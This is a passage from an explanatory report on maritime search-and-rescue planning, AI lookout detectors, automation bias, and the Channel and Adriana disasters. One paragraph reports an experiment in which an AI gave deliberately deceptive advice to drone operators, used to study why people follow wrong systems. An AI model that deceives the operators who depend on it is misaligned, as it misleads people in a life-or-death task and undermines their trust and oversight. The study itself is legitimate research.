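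The 44% is too high because it was calculated on the assumption that somebody is still there to find. Suppose the SMC initially guessed there was a 30% chance that the boat sank and left no survivors. After four failed flights, that chance has risen to 76%, and the fifth flight's chance of finding anyone drops to about 11%. The drop comes almost entirely from the SMC's initial guess, which may be based on little more than the sea state and the age of the boat.

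A survival model estimates how long a person could stay alive, based mainly on water temperature and the person's build and clothing. If it puts the chance that someone in the water is still alive at 0.2, the fifth flight has about a 0.02 chance of a live rescue. The facts that most affect the estimate are the least certain. A sister may know that her brother owned an immersion suit, but not whether he put it on. Someone in a raft can survive for days after a swimmer would have died, so an official should ask which of the two the model assumed.

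The planner must judge whether one chance in fifty is enough to justify a flight, and that depends on what the service would give up. On a calm morning with a second helicopter on standby, many people would think the chance of saving a life justifies the flight. In a gale, the same flight endangers the crew, and if the helicopter is the only one on the coast, sending it also leaves everyone else without cover. As with launching a lifeboat, better estimates of these risks would not determine how much risk is acceptable.

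Further flights may look hopeless because crews have already searched A and B well, but they would look just as hopeless if A and B were the wrong places to search. A low chance of success can also be a reason to search more instead of stopping. For some distress alerts supported by other information, the 2009 rules advised planners to consider more aircraft or time if the SAROPS plan had less than a 75% chance of success. In the example, reaching 75% would take the equivalent of about 2.6 flights, divided as well as possible between the two areas.

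Before signing, the official should therefore check the inputs as well as the result. The most useful questions are which scenarios the planner left out, whether the flown tracks match the plan, and how the map would change if the favourite scenario had half its weight. Whitehead writes that officers should be prepared to justify their actions. A log that contains only the final percentage gives them very little evidence to justify suspending a search. If the log also records each weight and the reason for it, an officer who hears a week later that the skipper had talked about the northern bay can add that scenario and run the search again from the beginning.

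## Can a crew rely on an AI lookout and still check it?

When software helps a crew search, the SMC needs a sweep width for the software and its operator together, because a person the software detects will still be missed if the operator dismisses the alert. The crew also needs to know what the software tends to miss. Makers and researchers have published accuracy figures for such systems, but few of those figures provide either piece of information.

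### From video to an alert

A typical detector splits video into still pictures and shrinks each one to a size its processor can manage. A *neural network*, a program whose settings come from training examples, then draws boxes around areas that may contain something of interest. Each box has a label, such as "person" or "boat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software merges boxes that probably show the same object and drops those that score below a threshold. The operator sees the remaining boxes as marks on the screen. Some systems also wait until the same object appears in several pictures in a row before marking it.

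Shrinking a drone picture can make a detector miss a swimmer. In *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) show a person about 23 by 26 pixels in size in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. They cut the width and height of every picture to a third, which left the person about 8 by 9 pixels, roughly a quarter of the area of a browser tab icon. Cutting the picture into tiles and running the detector on each can avoid this problem. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) uses this method, with tiles that depend on the drone's altitude. However, more tiles require more processing for each picture, and a small drone carries little computing power.

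Many things at sea also look like people. *Maritime Search and Rescue Missions with Aerial Images* (Martinez-Esteso, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) lists debris, buoys, marine animals, rocks, waves, foam, reflections and changing light. A wave can hide a head for seconds at a time, and glare can remove the contrast between skin and water. Fast flight blurs the image, and one thermal-camera system in the survey gave inconsistent results because blur distorted the shapes of objects.

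Detectors can also miss craft unlike those in their training pictures. SeaDronesSee, a widely used set of drone pictures, labels swimmers, life-saving appliances, buoys, jet-skis and boats, and the boats are speedboats. A detector trained only on these pictures has no example of a half-sunk wooden fishing boat or a crowded rubber dinghy, so it may give one a low score or fail to draw a box around it. Developers could add such pictures, but Martinez-Esteso and colleagues explain that labelled data from real settings is hard to get. Many developers therefore generate artificial pictures, which can show rare craft in any weather, but only in ways their designers thought of.

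A higher threshold shows the operator fewer false alarms from foam but misses more swimmers, and a lower one does the reverse. No threshold avoids both errors unless the software scores every swimmer above every patch of foam.

### What the datasets measure

Researchers describe a detector's mistakes using *recall*, the percentage of the people in the pictures that it finds, and *precision*, the percentage of its detections that are really people. Ning and Vandewalle measured both on MOBDrone, a public collection of drone footage of people overboard. They used recordings that the detectors had not been trained on, which is a fairer test than using other pictures from the same flights as the training data. The test set had 843 pictures and 835 people, some of them on boats or boards. A detection counted if its score was at least 0.25 and its box overlapped the true one well enough.

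On the original pictures, two ordinary detectors found 32% and 38% of the people. A third model found 37% using simulated data from an *event camera*, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. When the researchers added the blur of a tenth-of-a-second exposure, the ordinary detectors found 22% and 30%. For the event model, the researchers reused the 37% from the unblurred video because they assumed an event camera would avoid the blur. Trials with a real event camera at sea would have to confirm that.

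The published percentages imply that the event model found about 311 people and made about 328 false detections, in pictures that span some seven minutes of video. An operator would probably get far fewer separate alerts, since one buoy can produce a false detection in dozens of successive pictures. But over half of the test pictures contained a person. On a real search almost none do, so a much smaller share of the detections would be people.

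Ning and Vandewalle trained small models from scratch on fewer than 6,000 pictures, and larger models with more training would probably do better. The scoring is also stricter than a rescue requires, because a badly placed box can still make an observer look at the right patch of water. More worryingly, all three systems scored close to zero on one of the five test recordings. A crew flying in similar conditions would have a lookout that found almost nobody, and they could not tell this from the average score over all five recordings.

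Reported figures are much higher for a narrower task. Zelim, a Scottish company, reports that its ZOE system detected 97% of simulated falls from a cruise ship over 90 days at sea, with fewer than one false alarm a day. New Atlas's *New vision system trims the terror of "man overboard"* reports that Lloyd's Register, which surveys and certifies ships, certified the system against an international standard on 14 April 2026. Independent certification makes this stronger than an ordinary company claim. But the cameras are fixed to the ship and detect a person falling past its side, at short range and at a known place. That is a different task from searching a hundred square miles of sea for the head of someone who has been drifting for six hours.

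### Why accuracy is not sweep width

Recall measures detection in a single picture, but a drone takes many pictures of a swimmer as it passes over. If a detector has a 37% chance of spotting the swimmer in each picture and its misses are independent, ten pictures give it a 99% chance of at least one detection. But if it misses because the sun is on the water, it will miss in all ten. In the extreme case, where it always succeeds in 37% of conditions and always fails in the rest, ten pictures are no better than one. A recall of 37% on a dataset is therefore compatible with anything from a 37% to a 99% chance of detecting the swimmer during a whole pass.

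Datasets also leave out distance, which a *lateral range curve* takes into account. It plots the chance that a craft detects an object during one straight pass against the distance between the object and the track at their closest. If P(x) is that chance at distance x, the sweep width W is the area under the curve on both sides of the track:

W = ∫ P(x) dx

Suppose trials of an AI camera gave these chances of detecting a swimmer.

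| Distance to either side (nautical miles) | Calm sea | Rough sea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Beyond 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In a calm sea, the sweep width is 2 × 0.1 × (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30) = 0.36 miles. In a rough sea, it is 0.17 miles. An aircraft that flies 400 miles of track over 200 square miles has a coverage of 0.72 in the calm sea and 0.34 in the rough sea. Under random search, its probability of detection is 0.51 and 0.29, respectively. An SMC who entered the calm-sea sweep width on a rough day would record more than twice the true coverage.

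Measuring such a curve takes a lot of flying. The testers put dummies in the water at distances they know and the crew doesn't, then count detections and misses. If the chance of detection is about 60%, they need roughly 90 passes to estimate it to within ten percentage points either way. Testing three distances in each of four sea states would take more than 1,000 passes for one kind of object and one camera.

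### The Coast Guard's plan for LOOKOUT

The US Coast Guard wants to measure an AI lookout in these terms. Defense Daily reports that it published a notice on 26 October 2026 of its plan to assess a marine vision tool from the company LOOKOUT, under a cooperative research agreement. The tool would detect targets automatically during search and rescue. According to ExecutiveGov, the Coast Guard's research centre wants to establish "a reliable coverage factor" to support lateral range curves based on data. Usually the curve is used to calculate the sweep width, which is then used to calculate coverage. In either order, the test would produce the kind of number that a search planner needs.

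The Coast Guard also plans to examine how well the tool works with existing systems, how to handle the data, and whether the tool improves the way crews work. The Coast Guard would supply staff and video feeds, and the company would help install the equipment, provide support and collaborate on a summary report. Because the company has a reason to present its own product well, the raw counts of detections and misses would be more useful to other services than the summary.

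No results exist yet. The notice described a proposed agreement and invited comments until 25 November 2026, and the Coast Guard said it would consider other qualified organisations. The agency has made similar plans before. Sea Technology's *Zelim to Develop AI for USCG SAR* describes an earlier agreement to develop an objective way to compare AI detection with accepted standards. In June 2025 the U.S. Coast Guard (2025) said it intended to evaluate a neural network from Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, in changing conditions at sea. The Coast Guard does not appear to have published a sweep width from either project.

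The new plan requires the technology to work with video from any compatible source, which is convenient for a service with many kinds of camera but makes the measurement harder. A detector that finds a swimmer half a mile away through a stabilised zoom lens may miss one at that distance through a cheap fixed lens, so each camera would need its own curve.

ExecutiveGov's account mentions neither false alerts nor the alert threshold. A detection curve means little without them, because a maker can raise every point on it by lowering the threshold. A useful report would give false alerts per hour beside each curve and count a detection only when the operator accepted it.

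### Twenty-four false alerts

An invented flight shows why the false-alert rate matters so much. An aircraft searches for four hours, and its detector raises one false alert every ten minutes, which makes 24. There is a 0.2 chance that a person is in the area, and the detector finds 90% of the people it passes. The expected number of real alerts is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The share of alerts that are real is then:

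0.18 ÷ (24 + 0.18) = 0.7%

Although this detector finds nine people in ten, more than 99% of its alerts are false. Over many flights like this one, a crew would check about 133 false alerts for each real one. Even if a radio call had raised the chance that someone was there to 90%, only about 3% of the alerts would be real.

Each check takes two minutes, so 24 of them take 48 minutes, a fifth of the flight. Whitehead's 15% allowance for turns and sightings would cover only 36 minutes. The aircraft in the previous section's example would fly 320 miles of track instead of 400, and its probability of detection would fall from 0.63 to 0.55. To make up for the lost track, the software would have to raise the sweep width by a quarter, from 0.5 miles to 0.625. If the service has a second operator to spare, having them replay the video while the aircraft flies on would avoid most of this loss.

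Changing the threshold moves all these numbers together. The figures below are invented too, and the last column ignores any loss of search time.

| Threshold | False alerts per flight | Detection if someone is there | Alerts that are real | Time spent checking | People found in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 95% | 0.3% | 120 minutes | 19 |
| Middle | 24 | 90% | 0.7% | 48 minutes | 18 |
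| High | 6 | 70% | 2.3% | 12 minutes | 14 |

At the low setting, checks take up half the flight and find one more person in a hundred flights, but the search track lost to them would probably mean missing more people than that. The high setting is pleasant to work with but misses four people the middle one would have found. The best setting depends on how long a check takes and whether the craft must turn back for it, so one that suits a drone with two operators may be wrong for a helicopter. A manufacturer that sets the threshold once at the factory makes this choice for every crew.

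People raise false alerts as well. OE Digital's *Zelim Showcases Its MOB Detection Solution in Canada* describes a national rescue exercise in which human searchers mistook buoys, lobster pots and reflections for people. Zelim's detection system, ZOE, processed video from a drone and marked the mannequin but did not flag these objects. The account comes from the company, covers one demonstration and gives no error rates. Still, it supports comparing an AI lookout with real observers, who get tired and make mistakes.

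### Following a mark and trusting a blank screen

Operators can accept a false mark, which psychologists call an error of *commission*, or fail to notice a swimmer because the software marked nothing, an error of *omission*. A crew can check a mark by looking again, turning back or zooming in. But when the software misses someone, the screen shows the same empty water as when nobody is there, so the crew has no mark to check.

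There is more experimental evidence on errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to agree with wrong advice was 9.0% among the public (143 cases) and 3.9% among the cadets (20 cases), so neither group followed the AI blindly. But although the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, they did not seem any readier to accept good advice. A lookout with the same habit would dismiss some correct alerts about swimmers as well as false alerts caused by foam.

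The study acknowledges that it tested only commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both errors. It cites research on aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag (omission) and acted on its wrong advice (commission). Those systems did not use AI, but a blank screen gives an observer equally little information with either technology. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Asking a pilot to turn the aircraft round takes an observer much more effort than correcting a label.

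*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. Rescue crews are specialists with a strong reason to care about the answer, so the laboratory figures may overstate how readily they would accept a false mark.

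I would expect that reassurance to carry over less well to omission.

 

Even motivated people lose alertness over hours of watching empty sea. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, and a swimmer is rarer than that on almost any search.

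The best argument for an AI lookout is that software doesn't get bored. If a detector and an observer would each find 60% of swimmers, and their misses are independent, together they find 84%. If the observer relaxes and finds only 20% of the swimmers the detector misses, the pair finds 68%. That is still better than the observer alone, but a search and rescue mission coordinator who assumed 84% would stop searching the area too early. The figure drops further if glare causes both the camera and the observer to miss the same swimmers.

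*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why people follow a system that is wrong. Participants worked with drones in virtual reality while an AI gave them deceptive advice, and the researchers recorded their brain activity. As participants responded, a signal over the front of the head was strong in those who resisted the advice and weak in those who gave in. Signals from the visual areas still reflected what was there. The researchers conclude that people who gave in had failed to register the conflict between the advice and what they saw, rather than weighing it and choosing wrongly. Brain recordings can't settle that alone, and an AI that deceives is different from a camera that sometimes misses things. If the researchers are right, though, a routine that brings the conflict to an observer's attention will help more than telling the observer to think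 harder.

Most evidence from ships' bridges concerns other benefits. In The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the shipping line CMA CGM's own fleet, describes using data from Orca AI, a watchkeeping system, to coach captains at his former company. He reports immediate safety improvements and says the technology helps able and motivated crews but does nothing for people who are merely content to be aboard. He advocates the system, and coaching captains after a voyage doesn't show whether officers notice what the system misses during one. But if he is right about crews, a sea trial with hand-picked operators would overstate the sweep width that an ordinary crew achieves.

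How much a crew can conclude from a blank screen also depends on the share of people the detector finds in that day's sea. Crews rarely know that share, and they can't work it out from the blank screen. In the invented flight, there was a 20% chance that someone was in the area. If the detector finds 90% of people and marks nobody, the chance falls to about 2%. If it finds only 40%, the chance is still 13%.

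### Do the proposed remedies work?

An independent lookout is the most direct protection against silent misses. One observer searches the water, or the unmarked video, without seeing the software's output, and the crew then compares the two sets of results. Part of this is already law for ships. Tsipursky (2026), in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, points out that Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing as well as by all appropriate available means, so a summary on a screen can't replace it. A drone crew of one has nobody to spare for this, but the display could hold back its marks for a few seconds so that the operator scans each scene first. An observer who looks into the same glare as the camera isn't truly independent, because the glare can hide the same things from both.

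Showing the software's confidence in each mark lets the operator check the most promising ones first. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a rescue system for tasks such as searching for earthquake victims. One operator supervises several drones and must approve every suspected target. The operator sets two confidence thresholds. Above the higher one, the drone stops and sends an alert with its confidence. Between the two, it scans further and sends a weaker alert that expires. If further scanning doesn't raise the confidence, the drone dismisses the object.

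Letting low-scoring alerts expire saves a busy operator from many false alarms, but a face that scores low on both scans will disappear from the screen if the operator is dealing with another drone. A list of expired alerts, with their pictures and positions, would let someone review them after the flight.

Scores also mean different things in different products. In Ning and Vandewalle's test on blurred pictures, between 31% and 51% of the marks were real people at a threshold of 0.25, depending on the detector. A crew that changes systems therefore can't assume that 0.25 means the same on the new one. A swimmer whom the software never boxed has no score. Shading the water where glare, blur or distance makes detection unreliable would help more with such misses. It would show the observer where to look and the SMC which parts of the area the craft had not properly searched.

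*Seeded test targets* are objects that a service plants to measure whether crews find them. They can be dummies in the sea or pictures of swimmers inserted into the video. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags, partly to keep screeners alert. Seeding makes targets less rare, and the miss rates of 7% and 30% in Wolfe's experiment suggest that this should reduce misses. It also lets the service measure the miss rate of its own crews.

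The method has drawbacks. A dummy in a live search can send a helicopter the wrong way, so services should plant dummies only in exercises. The software needs to label an inserted picture as a test as soon as an operator responds to it. Inserted pictures may also look unlike real swimmers, and crews then learn to spot the insertions. Small samples also give imprecise results. A crew that finds 17 of 20 targets has a measured rate of 85%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%.

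Planted targets that the software marks test how well operators handle alerts. To test whether operators still search unmarked water, the service also has to plant targets that the software is set not to mark. A crew that finds nine in ten marked targets but only one in ten unmarked targets is relying almost entirely on the software, and averaging the two rates would hide this.

Tsipursky proposes drills in which trainees practice disagreeing with the system. An AI assistant gives a reassuring summary, and the instructor supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee must state the summary's claims, identify the observations that would confirm or contradict them, and name what remains unknown. The team must also explain when to involve the officer or master who has authority to decide. Tsipursky makes this proposal in an opinion piece and reports no trial of it.

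The West Point result suggests that if instructors stage only cases in which the software is wrong, trainees may learn that disagreeing with it earns marks and start to dismiss good alerts. The drill should therefore also include cases in which the software is right and the trainee's first impression is wrong, and instructors should score both kinds of case.

Tsipursky's exercise is also easier than the real task at sea, because the instructor gives the trainee information that contradicts the AI. At sea, nobody tells the crew when a detector has missed a swimmer. A harder version would give the trainee twenty minutes of drone video in which the detector has marked nothing, although there is one swimmer in the glare.

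## What if human judgement is the part that fails?

Crews can miss a swimmer because they trust software that failed to mark anyone. But in the English Channel on 24 November 2021, officers relied on their own judgement when they stopped looking for a sinking boat, and more than 30 people died. Humans were at the centre of that operation throughout, in line with the Cagliari principle.

One argument against leaving such decisions to people is that experience can teach officers the wrong lesson. If most frightened callers turn out to be in no immediate danger, an officer who discounts their fear will usually be right, and may not see the error until someone dies. Colleagues who handle the same calls learn the same lesson, so a second opinion adds little. On the busiest nights, officers also have the least attention to give each emergency. Software doesn't get tired, and its makers can test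 it on a thousand old cases before anyone depends on it.

### The boat that Dover called Charlie

About 33 people left a beach near Dunkirk at around nine in the evening in an inflatable boat some eight metres long. Four hours later the boat was taking on water and passengers were ringing the French and British authorities, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and partial sinking of an inflatable migrant boat* (2023). The branch investigates accidents at sea for the British government without assigning blame. A public inquiry under Sir Ross Cranston later examined the response in more depth and concluded that the loss of life was avoidable (Cranston Inquiry, 2026).

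The SMC at Dover took the boat's first call at 01:48 and thought it might be a real emergency. Gold Radio (2025) reports that in later calls he repeatedly assured a 16-year-old passenger that a rescue boat was on its way. At 02:27 he broadcast a *Mayday relay*, a distress message sent on someone else's behalf that calls on nearby ships to help. The Inquiry attributes this decision to a gut feeling and to the lack of any aircraft that could have shown him the boat's condition. The decision was right, and anyone who uses this case against human judgement has to take it into account.

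The nearest government vessel was the Flamant, a French warship about 15 minutes away. It did not respond, and French criminal investigators were still examining why when the Inquiry reported. The SMC told the French rescue centre that the Flamant was closest, but he did not know that he could ask the centre to send it. Few merchant ships responded. The Inquiry believes that if the Flamant had gone, many more people, possibly all of them, would have lived.

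A British Border Force cutter, the Valiant, reached the broadcast position at about 03:24. The investigation branch estimates that the passengers entered the water between 03:12 and 03:33. A helicopter then searched an area that probably contained the swamped boat, but nobody had told its crew that a boat was sinking. The captain told the Inquiry that knowing about people in the water "does change things". The crew had to choose their own track spacing. They flew lines 0.7 nautical miles apart, which suits a search for a boat 6 to 10 metres long. In that visibility, they would probably have had to fly directly over someone in the water to see them. HM Coastguard had not formally planned the search, so it could not tell how likely the helicopter was to have missed somebody.

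The cutter Valiant picked up people from three inflatable boats that night. None of the boats matched what Dover knew about the incident it had named Charlie, but the SMC concluded that the second boat was Charlie. He didn't write this down or tell his colleagues. The log identified the first boat as Charlie, and nobody corrected either mistake. HM Coastguard had ended the Mayday relay before the Valiant was alongside any boat. The Valiant stopped searching at 06:46. The day watch believed the case was resolved and later closed it, relying on the handover and the log.

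For six hours, nearly all in daylight, HM Coastguard was not looking for the passengers. At 12:57 it heard that a fishing vessel had found bodies in French waters. Michael Tipton, the Inquiry's expert on survival, thinks most of the passengers were still alive when the Valiant arrived. He thinks some lived until about seven and a smaller number until early afternoon. Issa Mohamed Omar, one of the two survivors, remembered about ten people alive in the morning.

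### Why did nobody doubt it?

Officers at Dover were short of information. Bad weather had stopped the surveillance flight, the French centre's list of boats arrived late, and calls were hard to hear and kept cutting out. Staff rarely used the interpreting service. Several people might ring from the same boat and give conflicting accounts, so officers struggled to tell one boat from another.

Dover was also understaffed. It should have had three operational staff for search and rescue, but had only the SMC, a partly qualified trainee and a second trainee not yet qualified for operational work. The SMC answered emergency calls himself and got no break in a twelve-hour shift. The watch initially missed location details that passengers had sent to the centre's mobile phone, and left calls from the boat unanswered. A more senior officer should have reviewed the SMC's decisions, but that level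 was short-staffed too, and Dover was too busy to pass on the information a reviewer needed.

Neither shortage fully explains the last mistake, because the watchroom already had the facts that should have raised doubts. The Inquiry found a widespread belief in HM Coastguard that callers from small boats regularly exaggerated their distress. When the searchers found no sinking boat and the calls stopped, the SMC did not seriously consider that the callers might be in the water.

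A rough calculation shows how little those two facts should have changed his mind. Suppose he had started with a 20% chance that Charlie was really sinking. Phones always go quiet if a boat sinks, but suppose they also go quiet in 80% of cases when it doesn't, because the passengers reach safety or lose their signal. The silence then raises the chance of a sinking slightly, to 24%. If a search designed for intact boats finds a swamped one only three times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 18%. With 33 people aboard, that is still an expected loss of about six lives. The numbers are invented, but they show that doubting the callers is a separate error from reading too much into the silence and the empty search. An officer could have believed that four callers in five were exaggerating and still had good reason to keep searching.

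Training may not be enough to prevent this. The Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), the British government's interim response to the Inquiry, states that SMC training has covered confirmation bias since 2013, with extra sessions in June and August 2021. The disaster happened three months later. Staff on duty that night told the Inquiry that they had received no training tailored to small boats, so the extra sessions may never have reached them.

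Officers at Dover did better a year later. A second report with the same title (Marine Accident Investigation Branch, 2024) describes how they learned at 02:13 on 14 December 2022 that an inflatable might be in distress, and sent craft to find it. The boat broke up at about three. Rescuers and fishing crews saved 39 people, and at least eight died. The rescue was partly lucky, because a fishing vessel came across the boat very shortly after it failed. But the officers had not waited for proof that the passengers were telling the truth, and by then Dover had 24 more staff.

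### The Adriana

Overworked officers at Dover lost track of a boat. In June 2023, the authorities knew about a dangerously crowded ship off Greece for most of a day. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies* sets out the timeline. The inquiry covered Frontex but not the Greek coast guard, because the Ombudsman examines only EU bodies.

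The fishing vessel Adriana was sailing from Libya to Italy with an estimated 750 people aboard. At 08:01 UTC on 13 June, the Italian rescue centre alerted the Greek one, copied in Frontex, and passed on reports of dead children. A Frontex aircraft filmed the ship for ten minutes before running low on fuel. Frontex noted that the ship was heavily overcrowded and that no life jackets were visible, but also that it held a steady speed and course and seemed seaworthy. About 15 hours after the Italian alert, the Adriana capsized. Rescuers saved 104 people, and more than 600 died.

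Only the Greek centre could set the emergency phase, because the ship was in its region. Frontex could still have broadcast a Mayday relay. Its practice was to do so only if its own staff could verify an imminent danger to life and believed the responsible centre was unaware of the emergency or not yet responding. Frontex thought neither condition applied to the Adriana. It had no written guidelines on this, so the decision rested with the team leader in its surveillance room in Warsaw.

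Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer, who monitors the agency from within, concluded that it had met its obligations but should assess similar cases "more thoroughly". The officer noted that "imminent danger" had previously covered highly uncertain situations in which people were likely to die within hours. The European Ombudsman (2024) found no breach of the rules and took no position on whether Frontex should have sent the relay, but she criticised its practice of considering only official information and what it could verify itself. Charities in contact with the passengers had reported deaths aboard, which an aircraft could hardly have confirmed.

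Frontex contacted the Greek centre four times to ask for news and offer help, and received no reply. The Greek centre asked for a Frontex drone that evening, but for a different boat off Crete. By the time the drone reached the Adriana's last position, the ship was gone. Survivors and others have alleged that the Greek coast guard contributed to the capsizing, and Greek authorities were investigating its conduct when the Ombudsman reported.

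### What would an AI learn to call distress?

Two weeks after the Ombudsman's decision, Aphrodite Papachristodoulou argued in *Shipwreck after Shipwreck* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that AI could help Frontex grade emergencies faster and more impartially, because people who do so under stress are prone to bias and delay. She draws an analogy with judges who tell jurors to set their feelings aside, though she grants that emotion can also bring empathy.

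Her system would use weather, vessel type, thermal images and records of past incidents. It would distinguish the emergency phases according to court rulings and the criteria in EU law, predict danger, and recommend a Mayday relay before a shipwreck. She points out that the inquiry never examined the intermediate signals, such as Pan-Pan, which marks an urgent case without an immediate threat to life. A system that could recommend Pan-Pan would give staff an option between a Mayday and nothing. She wants pilot projects, continuous assessment and human oversight, and concedes that false positives could cause confusion when several boats need help at once.

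The obvious labels for training such a system are the phases that officers assigned in the past. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 crowded boats would have sunk without help, and officers assigned the distress phase to 60 of those. A program that copied the officers exactly would miss the other 40, but it would still get a perfect score in testing if the testers treated the officers' phases as the right answers.

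Real records contain such cases. In February 2023, a Frontex aircraft detected a boat off Italy with strong heat signals from below deck. Frontex considered the boat seaworthy and saw no emergency, but the boat was wrecked near Crotone and about 100 people died. If developers used Frontex's assessment as the label, they would mark that boat as safe in the training data, and they would mark Charlie as rescued if they used Dover's log.

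Outcomes make better labels than officers' opinions, but they have gaps too. If a crew reaches a boat in time, nobody learns whether it would have sunk, and a boat that disappears unseen leaves no record. Dover's staff were so busy in 2021 that they routinely failed to log information about small boats.

A program might learn the same belief about exaggeration from outcomes. If rescuers usually found that callers who said they were sinking were in intact boats, the program would learn to rate such calls low, and it might be right about the odds. The SMC's estimate of the odds in the calculation above was also reasonable. He needed to know that 18% was far too high to stop searching, which depends on what is at stake rather than on the data.

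Developers could instead ask experts to grade old footage against the written criteria. That would avoid copying past decisions, but the experts would first have to agree on what distress means. Papachristodoulou counts every unseaworthy vessel as in distress, even if it is not about to sink, and treats overcrowding as a sign of unseaworthiness. The Adriana was in distress by her standard when the aircraft filmed it, but not by Frontex's standard for a Mayday relay. Better footage would not have settled this disagreement, because it is about the law. A program could apply either definition more consistently than a changing team of officers, but people would have to choose the definition first.

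The broad definition would also stop the grade from helping an officer at a centre like Dover choose which boat to reach first. Nearly every smugglers' inflatable is overcrowded, so nearly every one would count as in distress. To help with that choice, the program would have to rank the boats, which requires finer judgements and much better data.

### Who would act on the warning?

Under the proposal, the AI would assist human decision-makers, so a Frontex team leader would presumably receive its recommendation and decide whether to send the relay. A relay might have made a difference with the Adriana, since merchant ships would have heard that the people aboard were in grave danger. But a relay does not guarantee a rescue. The Ombudsman mentions two cases in which Frontex sent one and the responsible centres apparently launched no operation. In the Channel, the relay brought neither the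 nearest warship nor any effective offer of help.

The Greek centre already had ample warning. It had the Italian message, the aircraft's video and two surveillance flights by a Greek helicopter, and it had directed several ships to the Adriana, notably to bring supplies. A computer's score of 0.9 would have added little. The Ombudsman also found that another country's rescue centre had explicitly ordered Frontex not to send surveillance aircraft to an ongoing emergency. An authority that doesn't want an aircraft there is unlikely to welcome more accurate information about the emergency.

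An AI warning might matter more after the emergency. If the system sent a time-stamped alert to several countries' rescue centres at once, a court could easily establish what officials knew and when. But an authority could use a low score to justify staying away. If it controlled the alert threshold, it could set the threshold so high that few boats reached it.

### A rule instead of a judgement

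Without using AI, a rescue service can also rely less on human judgement by adopting a fixed rule. The US Coast Guard instructed its officers to assume distress until February 2026, when it told them to weigh all the circumstances instead. It also changed "distress notification" to "emergency notification" where appropriate, to avoid prejudging the case.

The Coast Guard's main reason for the change is that the form of an alert should not determine the emergency phase by itself. It also cites decades of experience and wants to delegate authority to local commanders and search and rescue mission coordinators (SMCs) as part of Force Design 28, a service-wide reform. Shapiro adds that the old approach was "one-size-fits-all".

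These are respectable reasons. A beacon that goes off by accident in a boatyard doesn't need a helicopter. But neither the Coast Guard's message nor Shapiro's article gives the number of launches wasted or people saved under the old rule.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 alerts of one kind arrive and 50 are real. Under the old rule, crews respond to all 1,000. Under the new one, officers correctly downgrade 80% of the false alerts and wrongly downgrade 4% of the real ones. The service avoids 760 unnecessary responses but downgrades two real emergencies, or 380 avoided responses for each mistake. Many people would accept that trade-off if the flights were dangerous or the helicopter was the only one on the coast. If officers wrongly downgraded 20% of the real alerts, the service would avoid only 76 responses for each mistake.

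A wrong downgrade isn't always fatal, because staff in the lower phases keep making inquiries and can raise the grade again. But the first assessment can affect how they interpret later reports. At Dover, staff treated later calls from Charlie less urgently than the first, although each was a chance to learn the boat's new position. The Coast Guard could measure its own risk by following up every downgraded alert and publishing how many turned out to be real.

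The SMC needed a presumption that a distress case stays open until somebody shows that it is resolved. A presumption of distress at the start would not have saved the people on Charlie, because he had already acted as if they were in distress. An officer could show that a case is resolved by ringing the caller's number and hearing it answered aboard the cutter, or by finding the caller's name among the people rescued. Without such confirmation, the search would continue until nobody could still be alive. The Inquiry found that the search would have gone on at least throughout 24 November if HM Coastguard had not believed the case was resolved.

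This rule also has a drawback. When several passengers call from one boat, the centre may open several cases for it, and some would stay open after everyone was safe. Crews would then spend hours looking for boats that didn't exist while real ones were crossing. HM Coastguard now gives each caller an identifier and, when crews rescue a boat, matches the identifier to it, which should reduce the problem. The government does not specify whether an unmatched identifier keeps a search going.

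### Which error needs which remedy?

AI is most promising against errors that occur when a few people have too much information to compare. It could translate calls, group those that probably come from the same boat, and alert the officer when a case is logged as resolved but the rescued boat doesn't match the callers' description. An officer can check such an alert in a minute, and the program doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth. The Inquiry recommended investing "at pace" in technology to reconcile duplicate incidents. By July 2026, the Department for Transport was still exploring the market for this technology, though Dover had been using a tool for translated messages, positions and video since 2022.

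A cautious default is better when officers know roughly the odds but wrongly weigh the two possible mistakes. That was the problem when HM Coastguard stopped looking for Charlie, and it also applies to Frontex's relays. Frontex's guidelines could require staff to relay a Mayday for any overcrowded boat without life jackets unless the responsible centre has confirmed that it is coordinating a rescue. The exception matters because the Ombudsman, who asked Frontex to write guidelines, warned that careless relays can disrupt a rescue already under way. Such a default needs no training data, and an inquiry can easily check whether staff followed it.

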